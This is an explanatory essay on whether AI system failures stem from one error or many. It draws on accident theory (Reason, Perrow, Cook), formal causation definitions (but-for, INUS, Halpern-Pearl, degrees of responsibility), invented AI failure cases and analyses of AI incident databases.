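# Do AI system failures come from one error or from many small ones?

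## How accident investigators explain failures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. After a serious one, the operator often publishes a post-mortem, an account of what failed, why, and what will change. The practice is older than AI. Investigators in nuclear power, shipping, medicine and web engineering developed two ways of explaining accidents. Some look for the one error that started the accident and fix it. Others think a serious accident in a well-protected system requires several things to go wrong together, and they distrust any explanation that names only one cause.

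An invented case illustrates the difference. A pharmacy chain runs a language-model assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines by looking up doses in a table. In September an engineer uploads a new version of the table, which lists the total daily dose of one children's syrup in the column for single doses. The error has no effect at first because the chain does not yet stock the syrup. In November the syrup goes on sale, and over one weekend the assistant tells forty parents to give the full daily dose every six hours.

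The simplest explanation of this failure is that an engineer put a wrong number in a table. That is true and shows what to fix, but a fuller explanation, also true, includes several other conditions. The assistant had a filter that blocked any dose above the safe maximum, but the team had switched it off in the spring because it blocked too many correct answers. The tests for new tables covered only adult medicines. The pharmacist who read a daily sample of the answers did not work weekends, and a wave of flu had greatly increased the number of parents asking questions.

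A fault is a defect in a design, code, data, a reward or a procedure, whether or not it has done harm yet, so the wrong entry was already a fault in September. The trigger is the event that turned existing faults into a failure at a particular moment, in this case the start of sales. The disabled filter and the narrow tests are latent conditions, which are weaknesses that exist long before the failure and are harmless until something else goes wrong. "Contributing factor" is the broadest term and covers anything that made the failure possible, more likely or worse, including the flu. A root cause is the factor where investigators stop looking and that they propose to fix. Different investigators could choose the wrong entry, the filter or the tests as the root cause.

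### One cause, found by asking why

In the 1930s H. W. Heinrich, one of the first theorists of industrial accidents, depicted an accident as a row of five dominoes: a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or hazard, the accident, and the injury. The first was supposed to knock down the rest. As Hopkins (2023) points out in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Heinrich did not fully believe this model, and conceded that people with faults often do nothing unsafe and that unsafe acts often hurt nobody. Still, the idea that an accident is a chain of events with a starting point lasted longer than the domino model.

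Root-cause analysis is a formal way to search for the causes of a failure. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a range of tools more than a single technique. Once an event counts as a serious incident, a hospital typically convenes a team from several professions. The team reconstructs the events from patient records, staff interviews and work rotas, and finishes with an action plan. It works to a deadline, which was 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US when the paper was written.

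The best-known of the tools is the "five whys", which Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, traces to Taiichi Ohno and the Toyota production system. A team asks why a problem happened, then asks why of each answer, typically about five times. The team treats the last answer as the root cause and tries to fix it. Card works through a case in which a patient received another patient's medicine. The first answer is that nobody checked the patient's wristband. Nobody checked it because there was no wristband, and there was no wristband because the ward's wristband printer had broken down. The printer broke down because a label had jammed, and the label jammed because the printer was poorly designed. By this method, the hospital should get a better printer.

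Engineers have good reasons to like this method. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer who criticises it, explained on the blog Kitchen Soap that whoever finds the single root cause has found the bug, and fixing the bug ought to prevent a repeat. A single cause is also easy to explain and document, and it satisfies managers who want an answer quickly. Sometimes following the chain of causes leads to a remedy that nobody would have guessed. Card retells a favourite teaching story about a marble monument in Washington that was being worn away by cleaning. The cleaning was traced back to swarms of midges attracted by the evening floodlights, and the remedy was to switch the lights on an hour later. At the Lincoln Memorial, where this actually happened, the delay cut the midges by about 85 per cent, but the lights returned to their earlier time after complaints from tourists who had driven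 hundreds of miles for a photograph.

The chain of causes also depends on who is asking. Card shows that a second team could start from the same medication error and reason just as well to a different chain: two patients with similar names shared a room because staff could not rearrange the beds, because there were too few nurses for the influx of patients, because norovirus had struck the nurses, because staff had skimped on infection control, because the ward had a culture of getting the job done. The first team's chain had led to a printer instead. Card's full diagram of the case has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. Five whys would identify one or two of these, under 3 per cent.

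A count like that can also mislead, because the 75 entries on the diagram may not matter equally. Card points out that a perfect safeguard would do the most good close to the harm. If no nurse could give a medicine without first checking the wristband, then the printer, the norovirus and the culture would no longer matter for this kind of error. One correction can therefore be enough even when there are many causes. The worked example undermines only the belief that the last "why" marks the best place to intervene. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the five whys technique for "a very superficial review" and advises against relying on it for safety incidents that arise from a complex system.

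Peerally and colleagues describe a real case in which a surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, the wrong one brought by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. The investigators had named two causes, so focusing on a single cause cannot fully explain why the error happened again. The remedies relied on people being more careful and left it physically possible to pick up the wrong lens.

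### Reason's layers of defence

The best-known text of the opposing tradition is *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason reviewed several disasters in systems with elaborate safeguards, including the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He concluded that such accidents come from a combination of factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient" to cause the catastrophe. Some are active failures, which are errors by people at the controls and have immediate effects. Others are latent failures, which are earlier decisions by designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. These can lie dormant for years, like pathogens in a body that is not yet ill.

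The *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry accident combined an active failure with the conditions surrounding it. The crew made a glaring error by leaving harbour with the bow doors open. But they were also overworked and understaffed, management was pressing them to keep to a tight schedule, and an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities had left the ship trimmed nose-down.

Reason (2000) writes in *Human error* that the strategic decisions that create latent conditions may be mistaken, "but they need not be". For example, switching off a filter that blocks good answers may have been sensible at the time, even if its absence later contributes to a failure.

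Reason cited an American nuclear industry body's analysis of 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes, a little over two per event. Operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them, and most of the rest lay in maintenance or in decisions higher up. The figures support the claim that people blame operators too readily. They give weaker support to the claim that accidents always need several causes, because many events could have had only one cause even though the average was about two.

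*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) dates the "Swiss cheese" model to ten years after Reason's first model of organisational accidents. Each slice of cheese is a defence and each hole a weakness in it. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. If three defences fail independently, each one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. Hopkins, a sociologist who defends the model, argues that major accidents seldom come from that sort of bad luck. They happen because defences that were supposed to be in place were not. In the pharmacy, the filter was certain to fail after the spring, so the chain had one fewer defence than its managers thought.

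Critics, including the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson in print, have argued that Reason's Swiss cheese model is only the domino model again. Allspaw objected that it is still linear and encourages people to believe that removing one cause will protect them in future. Hopkins replied to Leveson by distinguishing two meanings of "cause". A falling domino is a sufficient cause, because the rest of the row must then fall, whereas a hole in a slice is a necessary cause, because the failure would not have happened without it (the but-for test). Nothing in Reason's model implies that one hole produces the next.

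Hopkins concedes that, under the but-for test, every event has endlessly many causes. For example, an injured worker would have been safe if they had stayed home that day, but no one learns anything from that. Hopkins would keep only the causes that someone was in a position to control. This is sensible, but the result again depends on the investigator's judgement.

Reason wrote in 1990 that the pathogen metaphor was "far from being a workable theory", and that it would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after each accident. To be useful, it needed warning signs that investigators could measure beforehand and that correlated with accidents across many systems.

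### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that such signs would help with the worst cases. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* describes the accident of March 1979 at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The valve's indicator in the control room read "closed" because it showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close. Pressure fell in the reactor core but rose in the pressuriser, a connected vessel, and the operators could not reconcile the two. They feared that the pressuriser would fill up, so they cut back the emergency injection of water, as operators at another plant had done in a similar accident. This deprived the core of cooling. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, counts four failures in all. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own,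 but the combination led to over half the core melting.

Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to this. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the first, interactive complexity, as the potential for unplanned interactions between components, in sequences that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that each part depends closely on many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because everyone can see what is happening when a part gives way. A university is complex, but its parts are coupled loosely enough that it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen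 in one rival design. Perrow argued that some accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning inevitable in the long run, however rare.

Perrow also explained why single causes are popular. The reactor's manufacturer maintained that one valve had failed and that operators had then neglected the correct procedure. Perrow called this a "discrete" accident, the kind owners prefer because they can repair the part, retrain the staff and keep the plant running. The manufacturer sent out new instructions to keep the water injection on. By Perrow's account, these proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the industry moved back towards the old ones. This is only one episode, but it shows that a fix made after one accident can contribute to another.

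The main objection is that management failures, rather than complexity, may explain such accidents. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and wrote a memo urging a warning to every plant with the same equipment. Departments passed the memo back and forth, and customers received it only after the accident. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that it was not, and that management failures readily explain it. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins also argues that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are too poorly defined to identify which accidents belong in it.

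Perrow knew about the memo and had recounted its history in detail. He answered that utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and that people could tell which one mattered only in hindsight. He added that some of the manufacturer's experts had feared that leaving the injection on would cause a different kind of damage. His first answer is persuasive about the leaking valves and odd readings that any large plant produces. It is less persuasive about a memo that identified the same action, on the same equipment, that later wrecked the core.

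Perrow later narrowed the theory considerably. In the encyclopedia entry, he concedes that preventable component failures are vastly more frequent than system accidents. He also says that Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Reason had built his case for many causes on these same disasters. But Reason asked whether several factors had been necessary, while Perrow asked whether anyone had done something seriously wrong. Both can be true of the same accident, since a gross blunder can be one of many necessary causes.

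Dulac and colleagues make another argument against this pessimism. They argue that Perrow was right that redundancy (more backups, more alarms) adds complexity, but wrong to treat it as the only engineering remedy. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling without foreseeing every path to disaster, just as they can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship can sink.

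### Cook, Allspaw and the case against the root cause

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, argues for the many-causes view in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a treatise of eighteen short points. Complex systems have many defences, so a catastrophe requires several failures together. These systems always contain flaws, which people treat as minor because each is harmless alone, and the mix of flaws changes as staff, technology and repairs change. Cook therefore considers it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, and says the practice reflects a social need for something specific to blame. He also argues that the usual remedies do little good, because an identical accident was already very unlikely and the new safeguard adds complexity.

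Cook was writing about patient safety. Allspaw applied the argument to websites, first in Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a commentary in which Allspaw called Cook's text required reading for the industry, and then in the later post on root causes. Allspaw wrote in that post that outages have several contributing causes, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient", and that looking for the root cause of a failure makes as much sense as looking for the root cause of a success.

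Taken literally, the formula supports the single-error view more than its users tend to admit. If each cause was necessary, then correcting any one of them would have prevented that accident. The engineer who repairs the table is right that this would have prevented what happened to the forty parents. But Cook and Allspaw are worried about the next accident, which will probably happen in a different way and involve the filter that is still off.

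Their view also risks fitting every accident. If every complex system is full of flaws at all times, an investigator who keeps digging will always find several, whether or not they contributed to the accident. Allspaw told investigators that if they had found only one root cause, they had not dug deep enough. An investigator who follows that rule can never conclude that an accident had a single cause. Perrow noticed a related gap in ordinary investigations. Investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but they don't look at the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

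The theory makes one testable prediction. It holds that an accident takes several failures because a system has several defences to get through. Reason inferred in 1990 that simpler systems, which have fewer defences, should need fewer pathogens to cause an accident. If an AI system has one check or none between an error and a user, a single fault should therefore be enough, and nothing in Cook's argument suggests otherwise.

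### A question that evidence can settle

Whether an accident has one cause or many depends partly on where people choose to stop counting. Two narrower questions don't depend on that choice: whether the harm would still have happened if someone had corrected one particular factor and left everything else alone, and whether a reviewer could have seen that factor beforehand with the information available at the time.

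In the pharmacy, three correctable faults pass the but-for test: the wrong number in the table, the disabled filter, and the lack of a test that covered the syrup. If any one of them had been corrected, no parent would have received the wrong dose. Without the flu, fewer parents would have asked, but some still would have. Some of the faults were easier to find beforehand than others. The wrong number was in one cell among thousands, and a reviewer would have had to check that row to find it. Anyone reviewing the assistant could have looked up the filter setting at any time since the spring, and a list of the tests would have shown that children's medicines were missing.

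The second question is easy to get wrong in hindsight because, as Cook warns, anyone who knows the outcome will find the clues more obvious than they were. The fair comparison is with the other releases that went out with a filter off and harmed no one. The first question is easier to answer for software than for a reactor. Nobody could rerun the Three Mile Island accident with a working valve, but the pharmacy's engineers can restore the old table, leave the filter off, and ask the assistant the forty parents' questions again.

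## Six ways errors can produce a failure

In the pharmacy, parents got wrong doses only when three faults were present together. In other failures, one error may be enough on its own, small ones may add up, one may set off the next, or several may share a source. The six patterns are single fault, conjunction, accumulation, cascade, overlap and common cause. Engineers who mistake one pattern for another can fix the wrong thing or stop looking too early. In the formulas below, F stands for the failure, the other capital letters stand for errors or changes, and an arrow means "is enough to produce".

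### The patterns and how to tell them apart

A single fault has the form A → F. For example, a developer mistypes the number of a crisis line in a chatbot's instructions, and everyone who asks for the line gets the wrong number. To test whether the typo is a single fault, an engineer can put the mistyped number into an otherwise sound copy of the chatbot and see whether the failure appears. Correcting the number ends the failure, but this is weaker evidence of a single fault, because correcting any one of the factors in a conjunction would end the failure too.

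A conjunction has the form (A and B and C) → F, where no smaller group of these errors is enough to cause the failure. The pharmacy's wrong entry, disabled filter and missing test fit this form. Introducing any one of them alone into a sound system does not cause the failure.

An interaction is a special case of conjunction in which none of the changes is a fault on its own. Suppose one team limits a medical chatbot's replies to 150 words, and another team moves the safety warnings from the start of each reply to the end. Either change alone is harmless, but together they make long replies stop before the warning. Each change passes its own tests, and the failure appears only when testers combine them. Hollnagel, Woods, Dekker and Cook, whom Allspaw quotes on Kitchen Soap, think accidents in general arise this way, from conditions that people usually create in the pursuit of success.

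In an accumulation, many small shifts add up past a threshold T: if a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ > T, then F. Suppose a company scores how much its chatbot flatters users. The old version scores 0, and above 0.8 people start to come to harm because the chatbot praises dangerous plans. The company gives the chatbot a warmer tone, shortens its criticisms, and makes it echo the user's opinions. Each change raises the score by 0.3, so the new version scores 0.9. An accumulation differs from a pure conjunction because one change can substitute for another. If engineers remove the warmer tone but double the effect of the shorter criticisms, the score is still 0.9. In the pharmacy's case, which is a pure conjunction, disabling the filter more thoroughly would not put a wrong number in the table.

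In a cascade, each error causes the next until the system fails (A → B → C → F), or at least makes the next more likely. For example, an AI agent booking a trip reads 3 May as 5 March, then books the hotel, hire car and museum tickets for March. Each booking is correct given the date it recorded. If someone corrects the date and runs the agent again, the later errors disappear or become rarer. In the pharmacy case, by contrast, switching the filter back on would not have corrected the wrong number.

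In overlap, A → F₁ and B → F₂, but people mistake F₁ and F₂ for one failure. For example, customers complain that a shop's assistant has "got worse" this week. A faulty calendar is giving some of them the wrong opening hours, and an overcautious filter is refusing others' questions about kitchen knives. Repairing the calendar ends only some of the complaints. Sorting the complaints by symptom separates the two groups.

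In a common cause, one error produces several failures (A → F₁ and A → F₂). Suppose a company uses one language model to draft answers about wild food and two copies of the same model to check the drafts. The model's training data listed a poisonous mushroom as edible, so a draft says it is edible and both copies approve it. A common cause shows up as failures that coincide more often than they would by chance, meaning that the probability that both checks fail is greater than the product of their separate probabilities of failing.

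A common cause is easy to confuse with a cascade, because in both patterns one failure can regularly follow another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives an example, adapted from Bertrand Russell, in which factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London go home a moment later. Silencing the hooters would not keep anyone in London at work, because both events depend on the time. Engineers can test software in the same way. If they prevent the earlier failure and the later one still happens, the earlier one was not causing it.

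### The but-for test and its blind spot

The but-for test gives the same answer for some of these patterns and a strange answer for accumulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. It appeals to people because it isolates whether an act made a difference, which they care about.

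The release with three changes scores 0.9. Removing any one of them would lower the score to 0.6, below the point where harm begins, so each change is a but-for cause. If the company also has the chatbot open every reply with a compliment, which adds another 0.3, the score rises to 1.2. Removing any one of the four changes would then leave the score at 0.9, and users would still come to harm. None of the four is a but-for cause, although together they produced the harm and the old version scored 0.

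Cook and Allspaw's formula, in which each cause is necessary and only the whole set is sufficient, fits the three-change release but not the four-change release, where any three changes are sufficient and no single change is necessary. The formula therefore leaves out some failures that have many causes.

Engineers often apply the but-for test by ablation, removing one component or change at a time to see its effect. With three changes, each removal stops the harm, so the engineers find all three causes. But no single removal stops it when there are four changes, and engineers who record only whether the harm stopped would get four negative results. They might conclude that none of the changes contributed, or search for a fifth that does not exist.

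Recording the score itself avoids the mistake, because it falls by 0.3 each time. If engineers can see only whether harm occurred, they have to remove changes in pairs. Four changes make 6 pairs, but twenty make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Adding the changes to the old version one by one can mislead engineers about the cause. The harm begins with whichever change is added third, so the change they blame depends on the order of testing.

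This kind of redundancy is also common inside AI models. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that experiments that alter one part of a neural network systematically miss causes that have duplicates elsewhere. As evidence of duplication, it notes that engineers can prune networks without losing much performance. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when researchers disable the main one, so the main one looks less important than it was.

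### Mackie's INUS conditions

Philosophers have tried to repair the but-for test. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asks what investigators mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie's answer is that the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were enough together, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit.

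Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. If E happens exactly when either C₁ and C₂ both happen or D₁ happens, then C₁ is an INUS condition of E.

Harm occurs if the release contains at least three of the four flattery changes. There are four possible sets of three, and each change is a needed part of three of those sets. Each change is therefore an INUS condition, even though it fails the but-for test.

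Mackie did not go so far as to conclude that A caused the harm. His 1965 account says a factor caused an event only if no sufficient set without that factor was also present, and here B, C and D were all present. Mackie compared such cases to a man shot through the heart by two bullets at the same moment. People hesitate to say that either bullet killed him, and Mackie thought they were free to adopt a rule if they wanted one. Legal theorists can use Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually existed. All four changes meet this test. Courts reach similar results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defendants are liable in cases with three or more factors, any two of which would have been enough, even though no single factor was necessary.

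One of Mackie's examples illustrates a common cause. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured and cannot bat. The substitute drops a vital catch, and the team loses. Either the missing batsman or the dropped catch would have lost the match on its own, so preventing only one would not have changed the result. Preventing the injury would have prevented both. Likewise, when one flaw defeats two safeguards, the but-for test can fail to identify either safeguard's failure as a cause and still identify the flaw behind them.

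The INUS account has a serious weakness, which Mackie later acknowledged. Taken by itself, it counts the Manchester hooters as a cause of the Londoners leaving work, because the hooters can be part of a set of conditions sufficient for their leaving, and lists of such sets do not show which way causation runs.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a system by a set of variables and an equation for each one that shows how other variables determine it. The equations give the causation a direction. They also let an investigator change one variable and recompute the rest to see what would have happened.

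Halpern (2015) explains the idea with a standard example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Her throw fails the but-for test, yet people would still call it the cause. Halpern's remedy is to hold some actual facts fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no choice of actual facts to hold fixed makes the shattering depend on it.

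The software equivalent is two clean-up jobs that are both wrongly set to delete a customer's files. The first runs at midnight and deletes them, so the second finds nothing to delete when it runs at one o'clock. Under the simple but-for test, the midnight job is not a cause, because the second job would have deleted the files anyway. Halpern's definition identifies the midnight job as the cause, but engineers must still fix both jobs to keep the files safe next time.

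The definition can also show that a flaw was present but did not contribute to the failure, which matters if complex systems always contain flaws for an investigator to find. In another of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C then shoots the prisoner. The first version of the definition, from 2001, wrongly counted A loading the gun as a cause of the death, because it allowed investigators to imagine that B had fired and C had not. A 2005 revision corrected this, and the 2015 version gets the right answer more simply by keeping to what actually happened.

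For the four-change release, the versions differ in what counts as a cause. Under the two older definitions, each change is a cause, because it would have been critical if one of the others had been missing. Under the 2015 definition, every pair of changes is a cause and each change is only "part of a cause". Either way, the engineers have to withdraw two changes to stop the harm.

In Halpern's example of unequal contributions, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, neither is a but-for cause, but the two together are the cause under the 2015 definition. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under that definition, because only A dumped enough to kill the fish alone. The law would typically hold B partly responsible too, and Halpern says the right answer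 is unclear.

The definition is influential but disputed. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and sets out twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. But every but-for cause is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions. The disputes concern backups, duplicates and pre-empted causes, so a post-mortem needs the more elaborate definitions mainly when removing a suspected cause would not have prevented the failure.

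### Degrees of responsibility

Calling all four changes causes, or parts of causes, doesn't distinguish them from the changes in the smaller release. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. In an election won 6–5, the outcome already depends on each winning vote, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one winning vote, so each has a degree of 1/6.

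Each change in the three-change release has a degree of 1, because removing it alone stops the harm. In the four-change release, one other change must be removed before any given change becomes critical, so N is 1 and each change has a degree of 1/2. With n equal changes, the degree is 1/(n − 2) for n of at least 3. Ten changes would make the release much worse, raising the flattery score to 3.0, but each would have a degree of only 1/8. Each team could truthfully say that removing its own change alone would not have stopped the harm.

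These numbers are not shares of the harm, since they add up to 3 in the three-change release and to 2 in the larger one. They also ignore how much each change contributes. Suppose one change adds 0.65 and two others add 0.1 each, for a total of 0.85. Removing any one stops the harm, so all three have a degree of 1, although the first adds more than six times as much as either of the others. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge the problem and say "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They suggest addressing it by giving variables different weights.

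In Chockler and Halpern's terminology, blame also depends on what someone knew. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they thought possible. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and each thinks any of them is equally likely to have the one live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, although only one killed the prisoner. An engineer who ships one of the flattery changes might think the release is equally likely to contain two, three or four of them. The engineer's degree of responsibility would be 0, 1 or 1/2 respectively, so their degree of blame is the average, 1/2. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what the person should have known. By that standard, not knowing how many changes the release contained would not excuse an engineer who could easily have looked up the list.

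Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply these ideas to accidents involving several AI agents and robots. They say existing methods identify a single cause even when either of two commands would have been enough to cause the accident. Their system assigns each such command a degree of responsibility of 1/2, then reruns the incident without the supposed cause to check that the risk falls. In tests on groups of language models solving arithmetic problems, it cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third of the baseline's. The rerun is exact only if engineers can restore the same models and random settings. With vendor-hosted models, they have to repeat the run many times, and the result is statistical.

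### Hard cases for counting

None of these definitions alone settles how many errors there were. Suppose a bug passes five checks before release, and any one of the checks could have stopped it. The bug and the five misses are each but-for causes, which makes six errors. But if all five checks used the same test data, and the data lacked the case that mattered, then the five misses have a common cause, and adding that case could have prevented them all. That makes two errors, the bug and the gap in the data. An investigator who asks why this release failed and the previous one didn't will name only the bug, because both releases went through the same five checks.

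The degree of responsibility also depends on the release rule. If two checks must flag a release to stop it, repairing only one check would not have helped. Each miss then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, while the bug still has a degree of 1. If some of the five checks covered only spelling mistakes or privacy problems, missing the bug was not a defect in those checks, even though a broader check would have prevented the harm.

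It can also be hard to say whether a bad default was an error if someone chose it deliberately. Suppose a company lets its coding agent run commands without asking users to confirm them, because users had complained about constant prompts. Nothing goes wrong for a year. Then a bug makes a new tool issue a command to delete the wrong folder, and the agent runs it. Assuming that a user would have refused the command, the bug and the default both pass the but-for test. But the default may not have been an error, because, like switching off the pharmacy's filter, it may have been a sensible trade of some risk for convenience.

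People will often leave such a default off the list because it was normal. Judgements about what is normal affect what people call a cause, and Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) refines the formal definition to account for them. Mackie's explanation is that every causal question assumes a background, or "causal field". If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, we are comparing him with his younger self, and a dose of radiation may be the answer. If we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the radiation is part of the background and can't be the answer. In the same way, the tool's bug explains why the agent deleted files this week and not last week, while the default explains why this company lost files when a rival using the same faulty tool did not. Mackie thinks the choice between treating a feature as background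 and treating it as a possible cause is generally arbitrary, as long as nobody treats it as both at once.

One decision can also produce many bugs. Suppose a manager decides that a model will translate a chatbot's safety instructions into forty languages without a human check, and twelve of the translations omit the word "not". Each bug harms only the people who use that language. Reversing the decision in time would have prevented all twelve bugs, but after the release, engineers have to correct each translation separately. The number of errors therefore depends on when we imagine the correction being made.

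Mackie made the same point about drinking. An experiment that compares people who drink wine with people who don't would show that wine causes intoxication. One that varies the wine's ingredients separately would show that only the alcohol was needed. Both findings are true, and they differ because the experiments vary different things.

The flattery example has several correct counts for this reason. If the company can only roll back the four-change release as a whole, there is one cause, and removing it takes the score from 1.2 to 0. If engineers can withdraw the changes separately, no single change is a but-for cause of the harm, but withdrawing any of the six pairs would stop it. If they ask why the score reached 1.2 rather than why users were harmed, each of the four changes is a but-for cause, because the score would have been 0.9 without it. Halpern makes a similar point about a forest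 fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Neither alone is a cause of there being a fire, but each becomes one if the model also includes the fire's intensity.

Investigators can therefore say whether a failure came from one error or many only after they specify the level of description, including what counts as one change and which outcome they are explaining, and which corrections were possible and when. Two teams that agree on these points and can rerun the system should arrive at the same number of errors.

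## What incident databases and outage studies have counted

People who compile records of AI incidents can rarely rerun the systems that failed. They work from news stories or other people's post-mortems, and each group classifies causes by its own rules. To interpret their totals, a reader needs to know who reported the incidents, whether anyone classified the causes, whether an incident could be assigned more than one cause, and how many incidents were.

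### Public databases

The AI Incident Database is one of the largest public collections of AI incidents. Its founders modelled it on the shared accident records that helped make commercial flying safer. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents it held in March 2025, which were based on 4,743 reports. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors review it. Most reports are news or trade-press articles, and each incident has between one and 58 of them. The editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm" in which an AI system is "implicated", so an incident can be included without anyone having established what caused the harm.

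Researchers add causes to the entries later, if at all, using one of several classification schemes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy deals with technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for incidents whose exact causes outsiders seldom know. An annotator starts with the system's goal, which press reports nearly always give. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, infers which technology the system probably used, and uses both to infer what probably went wrong. In one example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested him. The annotators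 took the goal, translation, from news reports. To infer the technology and the failure, they also drew on earlier incidents and experts' general knowledge of translation software.

Pittaras and McGregor labelled 41 incidents, about an eighth of the AI Incident Database at the time, and found an average of 3.78 technical causes in each. They marked about half of all their labels, including those for goals and technologies, as "potential" rather than "known". In the database's *GMF* guide, a known failure "almost certainly contributes" to the incident and a potential one "probably contributes". Under either definition, a failure can count even if the incident would have happened without it. The average therefore counts suspected contributing factors, some of which might not have been necessary for the incident, so it supports the many-causes view less strongly than it appears to.

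The labels also overlap. Three of the most common are "limited dataset", "distributional bias" and "generalization failure". Suppose a company trains a face-recognition system on too few photographs of dark-skinned people, and the system misidentifies a dark-skinned man. All three labels describe the same fault, and adding the missing photographs might correct it. Annotators who consult earlier incidents may also repeat an earlier guess, which makes several records look like independent evidence for it.

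Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) covered far more of the database, 874 incidents, in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Two of them independently assigned each incident one or more of eight failure categories and resolved their disagreements as they went. After two practice rounds, their agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They found an unreliable model in 50 per cent of incidents, harmful, biased or inappropriate output in 32 per cent, irresponsible or unintended use in 31 per cent, and malicious use in 28 per cent.

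The totals for the eight categories add up to 1,350 labels, or about 1.5 per incident. If every incident received at least one label, 476 labels are left over, and between 14 and 54 per cent of incidents had more than one. The share is 54 per cent if the extra labels all went to different incidents, and 14 per cent if they were concentrated in 121 incidents. They could not fit into fewer than 121, because an incident can carry each label only once and four of the eight categories are rare.

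An incident with two labels does not always have two causes. If a fraudster clones an executive's voice to request a payment, the labels for malicious use and harmful output may both fit, but the output is what the fraudster wanted. By contrast, if a company's software wrongly dismisses employees and no manager checks its decisions, the harm requires both the unreliable software and the careless use.

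In the second case, the cloning tool may have worked exactly as its makers intended. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classifies 499 publicly reported incidents, attributes most of them to how people used the systems, and finds that most of the harm fell on people other than the users. Many of these incidents may have involved no technical fault, in which case the question of one error or many would not apply.

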